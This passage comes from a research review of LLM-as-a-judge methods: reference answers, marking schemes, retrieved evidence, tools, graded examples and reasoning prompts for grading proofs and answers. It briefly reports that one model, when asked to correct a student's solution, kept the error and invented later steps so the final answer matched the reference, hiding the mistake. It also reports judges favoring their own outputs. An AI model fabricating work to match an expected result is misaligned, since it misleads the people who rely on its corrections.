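| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1.36 | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.42 | +0.63 | +0.32 |

The researchers conclude that strong models can apply a marking scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The results could also be explained more simply by how generous each judge already was. Strict instructions lowered all three judges' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which makes a judge more accurate if it was too generous and less accurate otherwise.

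The rankings support this second reading. Ma and colleagues also measured how well each judge ranked the three proofs of the same problem. Strict instructions made the ranking worse for all three models, including the two whose MAE improved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.53 to 0.48. The strict prompt doesn't seem to have made any judge better at telling good proofs from bad ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from an overly generous judge's scores might have worked just as well.

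### When judge and expert use different schemes

In the main experiment, the judges had the same marking schemes as the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these schemes from the reference solutions. The experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality, and used the schemes as a guide without following them strictly.

To see how much the shared scheme mattered, Ma and colleagues replaced it but kept o3 as the judge and left the reference in the prompt. The MAE rose from 0.964 to 1.156 with new schemes that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in response to the same prompt as the originals, and to 1.196 with schemes that o3 wrote. With the reference alone, the MAE was 1.330, so replacing the shared scheme removed between half and two-thirds of the benefit of adding a scheme.

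The new Gemini schemes were presumably about as good as the old ones, since the same model wrote them in the same way, but they divided the points differently. With the new schemes, o3 ranked proofs of the same problem slightly better than with the originals. The loss was therefore mostly in matching the experts' exact scores, which a judge can hardly do without knowing how the experts divided the points.

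A teacher who writes a marking scheme, grades by it and gives it to the judge can expect something like the larger benefit. If a model writes the scheme and the teacher keeps grading by a standard the judge doesn't see, the teacher should expect the smaller benefit.

The experts' scores may also have been less independent than they appear, because the experts could consult an AI system's judgment while grading. If they sometimes adopted its view, they would agree with the judges more than if they had graded fully independently. The paper does not report how often this happened.

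### Errors that remain with both kinds of context

Even ProofGrader differed from the experts by more than one point on 23% of the proofs, and it gave too much credit about as often as too little. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs it had badly misgraded.

ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that had the sections and lemmas expected by the marking scheme, even if their central claim was false. It also tended to treat fatal errors as missing details. For example, one proof relied on a quantity never being negative, which simple counterexamples disprove, but ProofGrader gave it partial credit as if only the justification were missing.

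ProofGrader often gave too little credit to proofs that started badly. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tried one approach, abandoned it and then found a complete proof. A human grader scores the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and could give a score near zero. In other cases it deducted points twice for one flaw, first because the flaw left several steps of the marking scheme unearned and again for a "major error". In a geometry proof, one mislabeled point led it to treat everything that followed as unproven.

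Context also did not remove all favoritism. In a single run with both the reference answer and the marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but o3's 0.09 points too low.

### Wrong proofs that resemble the reference

Ospanov and colleagues obtained less favorable results with their 48 proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They created these proofs by manually inserting errors, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem, into correct solutions to match a target score, rather than collecting models' attempts. Without context, the highest QWK of any judge was 0.53. With the reference and the scheme, the highest was 0.69, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the average of 16 runs, which was still below the researchers' threshold of 0.70 and the experts' own 0.76.

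Context made several judges worse. The researchers discuss three of them, GPT-5 Mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B. Their full results show that the MAE also rose for GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-27B, which makes five of the 14 judges tested both ways. The table shows these five and three that improved, with each figure averaged over single runs:

| Judge | MAE, no context | MAE, both | Bias, no context | Bias, both |
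|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.15 | 1.38 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 2.06 | 1.62 | +1.57 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.77 | 1.92 | −0.14 | +1.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.44 | 3.07 | +1.04 | +2.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2.14 | 3.10 | +0.80 | +3.06 |

With context, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B were about as inaccurate as a judge that gives every proof full marks.

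Context made every judge less generous on the proofs that Ma and colleagues collected, but here it made 13 of 14 judges more generous. The difference may come from how the wrong proofs were produced. A correct solution with a few errors added still matches the reference almost everywhere, so a judge that compares the two finds little to object to. A model's own failed attempt usually looks quite different from the reference.

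Ospanov and colleagues also ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B on both sets of proofs, and the results support this explanation. On their own set, context raised the model's bias from +0.63 to +3.23 and left its QWK near zero. On the set from Ma and colleagues, context lowered its bias from +1.98 to +1.11 and raised its QWK from 0.47 to 0.70. A small model can therefore benefit from a reference answer and a marking scheme, at least when the wrong answers don't look like the right one.

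Real students produce both kinds of wrong answer. A student who half remembers the textbook solution, or copies it with mistakes, will write a proof like those of Ospanov and colleagues.

### How a marking scheme can mislead

Ospanov and colleagues give several examples of judges that found an error when given no context but missed it when given the marking scheme. In one example, a proof about dividing cupcakes among several people uses Hall's theorem, which states when every member of one group can be paired with a different member of another. The proof sets up the pairing wrongly from the start, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the experts gave the proof 0 points.

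Without the reference answer and marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 listed six major problems with this proof, including the faulty setup, and gave it 0.69 points on average over 16 runs. With them, it gave full marks every time and judged the same setup viable. GPT-5 Mini raised its score for the proof from 0.75 to 5.62 points. It withheld the points for the setup but gave partial credit for the later steps, while noting that they depended on the faulty setup.

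The researchers suggest three reasons. A scheme describes a correct proof step by step, so a wrong proof that mentions the right theorem seems to match it. A judge that scores each step separately may still give credit for steps that an early error has invalidated. And a judge that has to explain how many of 3 points a step deserves may start from 3 and deduct a little, without checking whether the step works at all.

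They add that larger models don't have this problem, but one of their own examples contradicts this. Gemini 3 Pro also noticed the wrong setup in a cupcake proof that the experts gave 0 points. It then gave full credit for the two later parts, and its average score over 16 runs was 5.25.

The comparison changed the output format as well as the context. Without context, the judge gave a single number, whereas the main prompt with context asked for points on each item of the scheme. Some of the harm could therefore come from scoring the parts separately. The wording of the prompt matters less. Across three prompts with the same context, Kimi K2.5's QWK was between 0.19 and 0.24 in a single run, against 0.33 without context. Qwen3.5-27B's was between 0.32 and 0.36, against 0.44 without context.

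A marking scheme could address part of the problem by stating which steps depend on which. The USAMO scheme for the polynomial problem does something similar by capping the total for a proof with a flawed last step.

### Telling the judge how to use a reference

Most questions people ask a chatbot have many good answers, so a reference answer is only one example. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether such a reference still helps a judge. They used 1,385 pairs of answers for which humans had already chosen the better one. The pairs came from five datasets covering general instructions, conversations, summaries and other tasks. Eleven open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters judged the same pairs, using references written by GPT-4o.

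The researchers compared their own prompts with those of two earlier benchmarks, LLMBar and HREF. The earlier prompts include the reference but explain little about its use. The new one tells the judge to check facts against the reference, to consider what makes the reference a good response, and to count material that goes beyond it as a disadvantage. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the humans, averaged over both orders of each pair:

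| Prompts from | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

Giving the judge a reference answer with little explanation improved results by about 2 points, and giving it one with explicit instructions improved them by 5.4. Shi and colleagues report the improvement as 6.8 points, but they measure it against the LLMBar prompt, which also lacks some of their other advice.

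The instructions helped most where an answer's appearance could deceive the judge. In one dataset, the worse answer didn't follow the instruction but had been written to look attractive, for instance through an engaging tone. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 67.8% to 74.9%.

Weaker judges usually gained more. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B lost almost a percentage point. With references, any two judges also agreed more often, on 81.4% of pairs on average, up from 76.6%.

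When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%. A strong judge gains little from an answer it could have produced on its own, but a better reference can still help. For the dataset with the deceptive answers, a human expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers being compared. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1.

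These gains amount to only five or six of the dataset's 319 pairs. The 23 references were also chosen from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its accuracy on those cases could only go up. The result for GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because the selection didn't depend on that model's errors.

### Finding an error with the solution in view

A teacher often needs to know where a student went wrong as well as whether the answer is right. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six models to find the first wrong step in solutions that all contained a mistake. One set had 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems, and the other had 2,077 solutions to harder problems, averaging 13 steps each.

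The models did this with the problem and the student's solution alone, then with the reference solution added, and finally with a corrected version of the student's own work in place of the reference. To produce the corrected version, the model received the reference and rewrote the student's solution with as few changes as possible. The table shows how often four of the models found the exact step:

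| Judge | Grade school: alone | With reference | With corrected work | Harder problems: alone | With reference | With corrected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

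Choosing a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time on the first set and 9.5% on the second. Even when given the complete solution, GPT-4o missed the first error in more than a third of the easier problems and more than half of the harder ones.

A reference solution often takes different steps from the student's, which makes the two hard to compare. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and doesn't use x. The student correctly finds the number of kitchens in one part of a space station but forgets to work out the total for the whole station. Nothing in the reference corresponds to the student's early steps, so comparing the two doesn't show where the student went wrong. The corrected version of the student's solution keeps x and the order of the steps, so the first place it differs from the original is the error.

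An analysis of which factors best predicted success supports this explanation. The most important factor was how closely the reference or corrected version matched the student's work up to the error. Whether the model could solve the problem itself hardly mattered. The task differs from the one Krumdick and colleagues studied, whose findings may seem to conflict with this result. Here the model was told that the solution was wrong, and in two of the three conditions it was also given the right answer.

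The method depends on the quality of the correction. The researchers checked a sample of 90 and found that more than 93% of most models' corrections were right, but only about 70% of those by Qwen 2.5 72B Math. Qwen often left the student's first error in place and made up later steps so that the final answer would match the reference. The corrected version therefore hid the error, which explains why the model did worse with it than without help. On the grade-school problems, it did barely better than chance.

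These models are all at least a generation behind the best current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. Srivatsa and colleagues also included no correct solutions in the test, so they can't show how often a judge with a reference would report an error that isn't there.

### Valid answers that differ from the reference

A judge that treats the reference as the only right answer will reject other good answers, as GPT-4o did in the circuit-analysis benchmark. Shi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this approach, with a prompt that told the judge to choose whichever answer was more similar to the reference. The 11 open models still did better with this prompt than without a reference, at 77.7% against 73.7%. But GPT-4o, which already judged well without a reference, fell from 86.8% to 84.6%.

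Marking schemes have the same weakness with partial credit. The experts who reviewed the schemes for Ma and colleagues noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to assign points to steps in the official solution. For one olympiad problem that asked for a numerical bound, the competition's own scheme gave points based on the strength of the bound a student proved, whatever the method. Gemini's scheme gave points for steps of the official proof, so a student who proved a weaker bound in another way could lose credit.

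To limit this, Ma and colleagues asked Gemini to list separate sets of steps if a problem had several known solutions, and to count only the set that gave the highest total. They also used the flexible instructions, which allow credit for equivalent steps that the scheme doesn't mention. The separate sets cover only methods that someone has thought of in advance. The flexible instructions leave the judge to decide whether an unfamiliar step is valid, which again requires the mathematical ability that the reference was supposed to replace.

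### Faulty references

References can also be wrong, but in open-ended tasks this seems to do little harm on average. Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's references with those of much weaker models. Llama 3.1 70B judged 83.2% of pairs correctly without a reference, 83.4% with references from the small model Tulu 2 7B, and 85.6% with GPT-4o's. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the corresponding figures were 71.0%, 73.1% and 73.5%. Even a mediocre reference can apparently help a judge choose between two answers. These averages could hide individual cases in which a bad reference led the judge to the wrong choice.

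The risk is greater if a problem has a single right answer. Under ProofGrader's prompt, the judge must treat the reference's final answer as the only acceptable one. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows this instruction will reject every correct answer and accept answers that contain the same mistake.

Such errors become more common as the share of wrong references rises. Chen and colleagues' circuit solver got 7 of 43 problems wrong. A judge that relied entirely on the solver's final answers would reject about 16% of students' correct answers, if these were spread evenly over the problems. Running the judge more times or having it reason more carefully would not help as long as it relied on the reference. But a teacher could find many of the wrong references by checking the problems on which the judge rejects almost every student's answer.

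## Giving the judge retrieved evidence and graded examples

Often nobody has written a reference answer, for instance when a chatbot answers a question about recent events. The judge's prompt can instead supply facts, through documents on the topic or the output of a program that checked the answer. It can also include other answers that a human expert has graded, to show the judge the expert's standard.

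*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that can be detected only by checking the documents. A chatbot received three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge given only this answer flagged no error in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

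They also tested three judges on 1,100 claims, each paired with a document that either supports it or doesn't. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Guessing would give 50%. The judges reached 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 without the document did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. Some gap is inevitable, because a judge that hasn't seen the document can't know whether it supports the claim.

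### How a retrieval pipeline works

If the documents aren't at hand, a program has to find them. An early system of this kind is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues presented in 2024. It checks a long answer in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense by itself. "She won it twice" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice."
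3. It drops facts that have no bearing on the question.
4. It looks up each remaining fact with Google Search and decides whether the results support it.

*FactAlign* (2024) repeated this procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its count of supported facts per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its count of unsupported facts at 0.82, so the choice of search engine made little difference on those topics.

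*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer pipeline that checks one claim at a time. It searches for passages by matching words and by comparing meanings, then merges the results into a list of up to 40. A small model sorts these by relevance, and the judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, reads at most eight. The judge returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. It also lists which passages support the claim and which refute it. If the verdict doesn't fit that list, fixed rules change it to "not enough information".

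One claim in the test was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions. In its reasoning, the judge concluded that the sentence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". The rules detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

### Errors that remain after a successful search

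Pavlíček and colleagues ran 293 claims through the pipeline twice. In the first run, the program searched small collections of evidence that human annotators had selected. In the second, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for the AVeriTeC dataset of real-world claims, a large archive of web pages. The table shows the accuracy of the final verdicts:

| Dataset | Selected evidence | Full collection |
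|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia claims) | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 (harder Wikipedia claims) | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The selected evidence gave the judge everything the annotators considered necessary for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence. The final verdict was still wrong for 56 of them, about a quarter. In 33 of these cases, the verdict was "not enough information", although the annotators thought the evidence settled the claim.

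The judge itself declined to decide in 15 of the 33 cases. In one, the evidence described a film as science fiction, and the judge would not conclude that the film wasn't horror. That seems reasonable, since a film can be both. In the other 18 cases, the rules had changed the judge's verdict. For example, the word "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" wrongly triggered a rule that requires extra proof for claims about what somebody said. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a system would reach by always answering "refuted".

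Pavlíček and colleagues also built an agent that could choose its own searches and decide when to stop, but the extra searching did not help. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent reached 54.2% with almost nine model calls per claim, while a single search reached 55.7% with about one. *SAGE* (2025), by contrast, reports that a judge of short factual answers improved when it repeatedly searched the web, summarized the results and refined the query. The two systems differ in their judges, tasks and sources, so it is hard to tell why only one benefited.

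### How much of the gain comes from the evidence

A judge can also search only when it is unsure. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is correct. If the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" are too close, the system adds the top three web results to the prompt and asks again. If the judge is still unsure, it gives no verdict. Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds so that at most 20% of its verdicts should be wrong, then measured how many answers it could judge under that limit.

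They compared this system with three versions that had no search results. Qwen3 8B was the judge, and it had also written the answers:

| What the judge received | Answers judged, TriviaQA | Answers judged, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 59% | 5% |
| The same, with a request to check its first verdict | 60% | 7% |
| The prompt for search results, with no results in it | 83% | 57% |
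| The prompt for search results, with three results | 100% | 74% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources, the empty prompt alone accounts for 52 of the 69 points gained, although Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the evidence. A judge that finds no evidence in its prompt may reject the answer, which is often the right verdict on hard questions. The retrieved evidence added 17 points on each dataset, which is still a substantial gain.

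Web search results change over time, so the researchers repeated the searches three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the share of answers judged on HotpotQA fell only from 74% to 72%.

### Results from code, calculators and proof checkers

Some answers are easier to check by running a program than by reading documents. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), judges compared pairs of answers using three tools: a fact checker modeled on SAFE, a code interpreter, and a version of the interpreter for math. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers, and the tools' results go into the prompt for the final verdict. If no tool fits, an ordinary judge decides.

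The tools helped most with code. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to 310 hard programming problems with wrong ones written by GPT-4. With a detailed prompt called ArenaHard, GPT-4o picked the correct solution only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. With the tools, it did so 72% of the time. The researchers suggest that judges may favor text that resembles their own. Running the programs gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on style.

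On long factual answers, the gain from the fact checker depended on the prompt. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% with a minimal prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the ArenaHard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first. The better prompt therefore achieved most of the improvement without any search.

Tools gave mixed results on math. On 116 word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, less often than ArenaHard without tools. On another set of math problems, judges with tools beat ArenaHard. On simple programming tasks, where good judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers also read 30 failures on tasks the tools weren't designed for. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18 the judge was wrong with or without tools.

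Even correct evidence may add nothing if the judge would have found the same errors without it. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell if a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, matched the original in words. The judge's accuracy was 84.5% alone and 84.0% with Lean's findings in the prompt. Those findings counted against only 47 of the roughly 1,500 statements, and the judge alone had flagged 40 of them. Lean's findings were right on five of the other seven, and letting Lean overrule the judge on all seven raised accuracy to 84.7%. Overruling the judge may be a better use of a reliable program than adding its output to the prompt, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

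### How graded examples convey a standard

A rubric can use vague wording, such as "mostly complete". Graded examples show the judge how the expert applies that wording. Suppose students are asked to explain why leaves look green. A prompt could show that "Because of chlorophyll" received 1 point out of 2, and "Chlorophyll absorbs red and blue light and reflects green" received 2. The judge can infer that naming the pigment isn't enough for full marks.

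There is no standard number of graded examples. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) uses three for ratings and four for classification in its shorter prompts, and more in its longest one. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) considers showing just two articles, one with the lowest score and one with the highest, to mark the ends of the scale. It also notes that if the judge writes a report before giving a score, a complete example would need a report too. This is difficult because experts write different reports on the same article, and no single one is correct.

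The graded examples can be the same for every answer, or a program can choose them for each answer. The grading system in *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) searches a collection of graded work for three examples similar to the student's answer. It uses answers to the same question if there are any, and otherwise searches the whole collection. Similar examples give the judge a closer comparison, but all three may have received high marks, and the mix of high and low marks among the examples can affect the verdict.

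### How the balance and order of examples shift verdicts

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested the effect of this balance by varying how many of the four graded examples in a judge's prompt showed an accepted answer. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about short videos matched the correct answers. It evaluated the same 200 answers each time. Two people had also graded these answers, with Claude Opus 4.7 settling their disagreements, and 56.5% were accepted.

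| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepted | Misses | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 63 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 73 |

When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 wrong answers. Its total number of errors was hardly unusual, because it now rarely rejected correct answers. Using mostly rejected answers as examples did not have the opposite effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting answers, so examples could easily strengthen this tendency but not reverse it. On a second dataset, mostly accepted examples also raised the judge's acceptance rate, to 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for humans.

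Only one set of examples had three accepted answers, and it also contained a different mix of question types. The researchers argue that this difference is unlikely to explain such a large jump. The judge was a small model that agreed poorly with humans (a kappa of at most 0.36) even when the examples were balanced. A stronger judge might depend less on its examples.

Even with only one example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on the full test set ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which of five examples was used. With four examples, the range was only about four points once the researchers left out the set with three accepted answers. Some of this variation may come from the answers themselves, since the model that wrote them also received the examples. Testing only the most favorable example would have shown a gain of 16 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain was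 6 points and could have been due to chance.

The order of the examples can also matter. Yao Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering them could change a model's accuracy by up to 30 points, so Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed. Some users save money by asking a judge to grade many answers in one prompt, where the other answers can have a similar influence even if nobody intended them as examples. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found that the verdict on an answer then depends on the other answers, their order and the judge's own earlier verdicts. Even a majority vote over 15 random groupings differed from the verdict on the answer alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous answer its own prompt.

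### When added context misleads

Giving a judge a document on the wrong topic can be worse than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues counted the errors Gemini 2.5 Flash reported in error-free answers. It reported 12.4 per answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source and 20.9 with a source for a different question. The judge apparently treated anything the wrong document didn't mention as a mistake.

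Passages on the right topic can also mislead the judge if they don't settle the question. In the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, the correct verdict for 65 of the Wikipedia claims was "not enough information". The pipeline got 49 of these right with the small collections, most of which contained nothing on the subject of these claims. With all of Wikipedia it got only 14 right, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Accuracy on the other Wikipedia claims hardly changed, so the drop on FEVER and FEVER 2.0 came almost entirely from claims that the judge should have left undecided. However, the researchers did not check whether good evidence supported some of the new verdicts.

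Giving a judge two correct texts can lead it to report a conflict between them if it uses either one in the wrong role. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check sentences in summaries of news articles. It wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when given only the article, and 70% when also given a good summary written by a human. A summary leaves out most of an article, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in another summary. But for questions with a single right answer, adding that answer to the source improved balanced accuracy by about 5 points.

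An outdated passage can mislead a judge even when it is accurate. TriviaQA includes a question about which North African country has a plain green flag, and the official answer is Libya. The search by Badshah and colleagues returned a correct description of the flag that Libya used until 2011. A judge that overlooks the past tense would accept "Libya" as an answer about the present.

Judges may also trust a source because it looks authoritative. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews several such findings. Molfetta and colleagues found that models relied too much on false but authoritative legal sources, and larger models seemed more susceptible. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that judges moved toward earlier scores in the prompt even when instructed to ignore them. But Lee and colleagues found that judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so the effect depends on the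 task and the form of the information.

Length by itself seems to do less harm than irrelevance. When Kumar and colleagues placed the right source among up to ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. More search results can still hurt, though. In one test by Badshah and colleagues on questions about little-known people and things, the judge could evaluate 48% of answers with three results but only 36% with nine. On three other datasets, the number of results made almost no difference.

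A long document is harder for a judge to use, even if all of it is relevant. Kumar and colleagues found that adding the source document raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0% for summaries of long documents. One remedy is to show the judge only the sentences closest to each claim. In another of their tests, these sentences made up 11% of the source, and the judge found 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole text. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge saw the full source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each error, false alarms fell to 2.88.

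*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers that tests how well judges use the documents they receive. Judges must apply its criteria in order of priority. For example, an answer faithful to the document should beat an unfaithful one, even if the unfaithful one is more concise. The best of 18 models, OpenAI's o1, chose the correct answer regardless of which came first for only about 55% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. All the judges received the documents, so the result shows that they used the documents poorly, but not how they would have done without them.

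### One claim with three kinds of evidence

In one test question, Badshah and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna, a surfer in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It answered "Steve Carell", but the correct answer is Johnny Depp. Qwen3 14B judged Qwen3 8B's answer.

Without retrieved evidence, the judge accepted the answer and called it a well-documented fact. Its response contained no sign of doubt, so a reader would have had no reason to check.

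The search then returned three passages, from Wikipedia, a fan site and IMDb, which all named Depp as the voice of this character. With these passages in its prompt, the judge rejected the answer on the grounds that Depp voiced the character. The evidence worked because it named both the character and the actor, so the judge only had to compare the answer with the passages.

The search might instead have returned only this passage: "Steve Carell is an American actor. His voice roles include Gru in *Despicable Me*." The passage is true, and it makes the answer more plausible because it shows that Carell does voice work. But it mentions neither the character nor the cartoon, so the right verdict is "not enough information". Badshah and colleagues did not test this case, and their judge could only answer "true" or "false", or give no verdict if its uncertainty was too high. The judge used by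 Pavlíček and colleagues could answer "not enough information", but seldom did so on such claims when the program searched all of Wikipedia.

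## Asking the judge to reason first or to review its verdict

A judge can have all the information it needs in its prompt and still reach the wrong verdict, as judges often did on ContextualJudgeBench. Multi-step prompting has the judge reason before it gives a score, or check the score afterwards, without adding context. Reasoning first helps most when the verdict depends on a calculation or a chain of logic, and it seems to help models trained to reason more than models that are only prompted to explain themselves. Having a judge review its own verdict has usually helped little.

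### Three ways to reason before scoring

The simplest form is free chain of thought, where the prompt asks for an explanation before the score but doesn't specify what the explanation should cover. This can help because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A model that gives the score first has to do all its checking within the computation for a single token, while one that reasons first can write down intermediate results and use them. To decide whether √74 equals 8.602, for example, it can first work out that 8.602 squared is about 73.99.

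Prescribed steps set what the judge examines and in what order. Yang Liu and colleagues introduced an influential early version, G-Eval, in 2023. A model receives the task and a criterion, such as the coherence of a summary, and writes a list of evaluation steps. The judge then follows the same list for every summary, so it is less likely to check different things in different summaries.

The third form comes from training. Developers reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in math and programming, and it learns to write long reasoning in which it tests ideas and corrects mistakes. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 work this way, and the Qwen 3 models can reason or answer directly, depending on a setting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, point out that this training teaches open models to solve problems and not to judge solutions, so the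 skill may not carry over to judging.

### When the reasoning only justifies the verdict

An explanation can change the verdict only if the model writes it first. Even then, the model may already lean toward a verdict and write whatever supports it.

*C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether judges detect an altered step in a chain of reasoning. o4-mini used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught the alteration, but when it missed one, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step", apparently without checking. It missed more alterations in steps with procedural words like "let" and "substitute", and caught more in steps with fractions or square roots, which it could verify. Its explanations sounded equally sure whether the verdict was right or wrong.

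Irrelevant features of an answer can also shape both the verdict and its explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. They used three prompts:

- The first asked for a verdict and a brief explanation.
- The second also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
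- The third made the judge write notes on each of these criteria, with quotations, before it could give a verdict. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone.

Padding one summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts in its favor by 4 to 11 percentage points with the first prompt, 9 to 14 with the second, and at most 2 with the third. A more confident tone had nearly the same effect. The list of criteria may have given the judges a way to justify their preference, since padding can be mistaken for completeness.

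The second prompt is a weak test of reasoning, however, because its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. The judges also declared many more ties with the third prompt than with the first. Without any labels or padding, they declared ties for 82–94% of pairs with the third prompt and almost never with the first. A tie was correct here, but the experiment can't show whether writing notes first also helps a judge find real differences.

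### Free and structured reasoning in mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges* (ICLR 2026) compared several kinds of reasoning on two human-graded sets of competition mathematics, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Free chain of thought often made the judges' grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades. One possible reason for the inconsistency is that free reasoning can take a different path on each run and focus on a different flaw. Structured reasoning often improved agreement compared with giving a score directly, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

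The most reliable method was comparative prompting, which needs only one call and has the judge explicitly compare the student's solution with a reference answer. Its correlation with human grades was among the three highest on all five models tested, and the highest on three of them. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that a reference helps much more if the prompt explains how to use it.

G-Eval, Chain-of-Verification and debate, which all use several calls, did worse than simpler methods. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts a response, writes questions that could expose errors in it, answers them and revises the draft. In debate, copies of a model argue with each other before the final decision. A likely weakness of all three is that every call depends on the same model's understanding of the mathematics, so a judge that can't detect a gap in a proof is unlikely to write a question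 that would reveal it.

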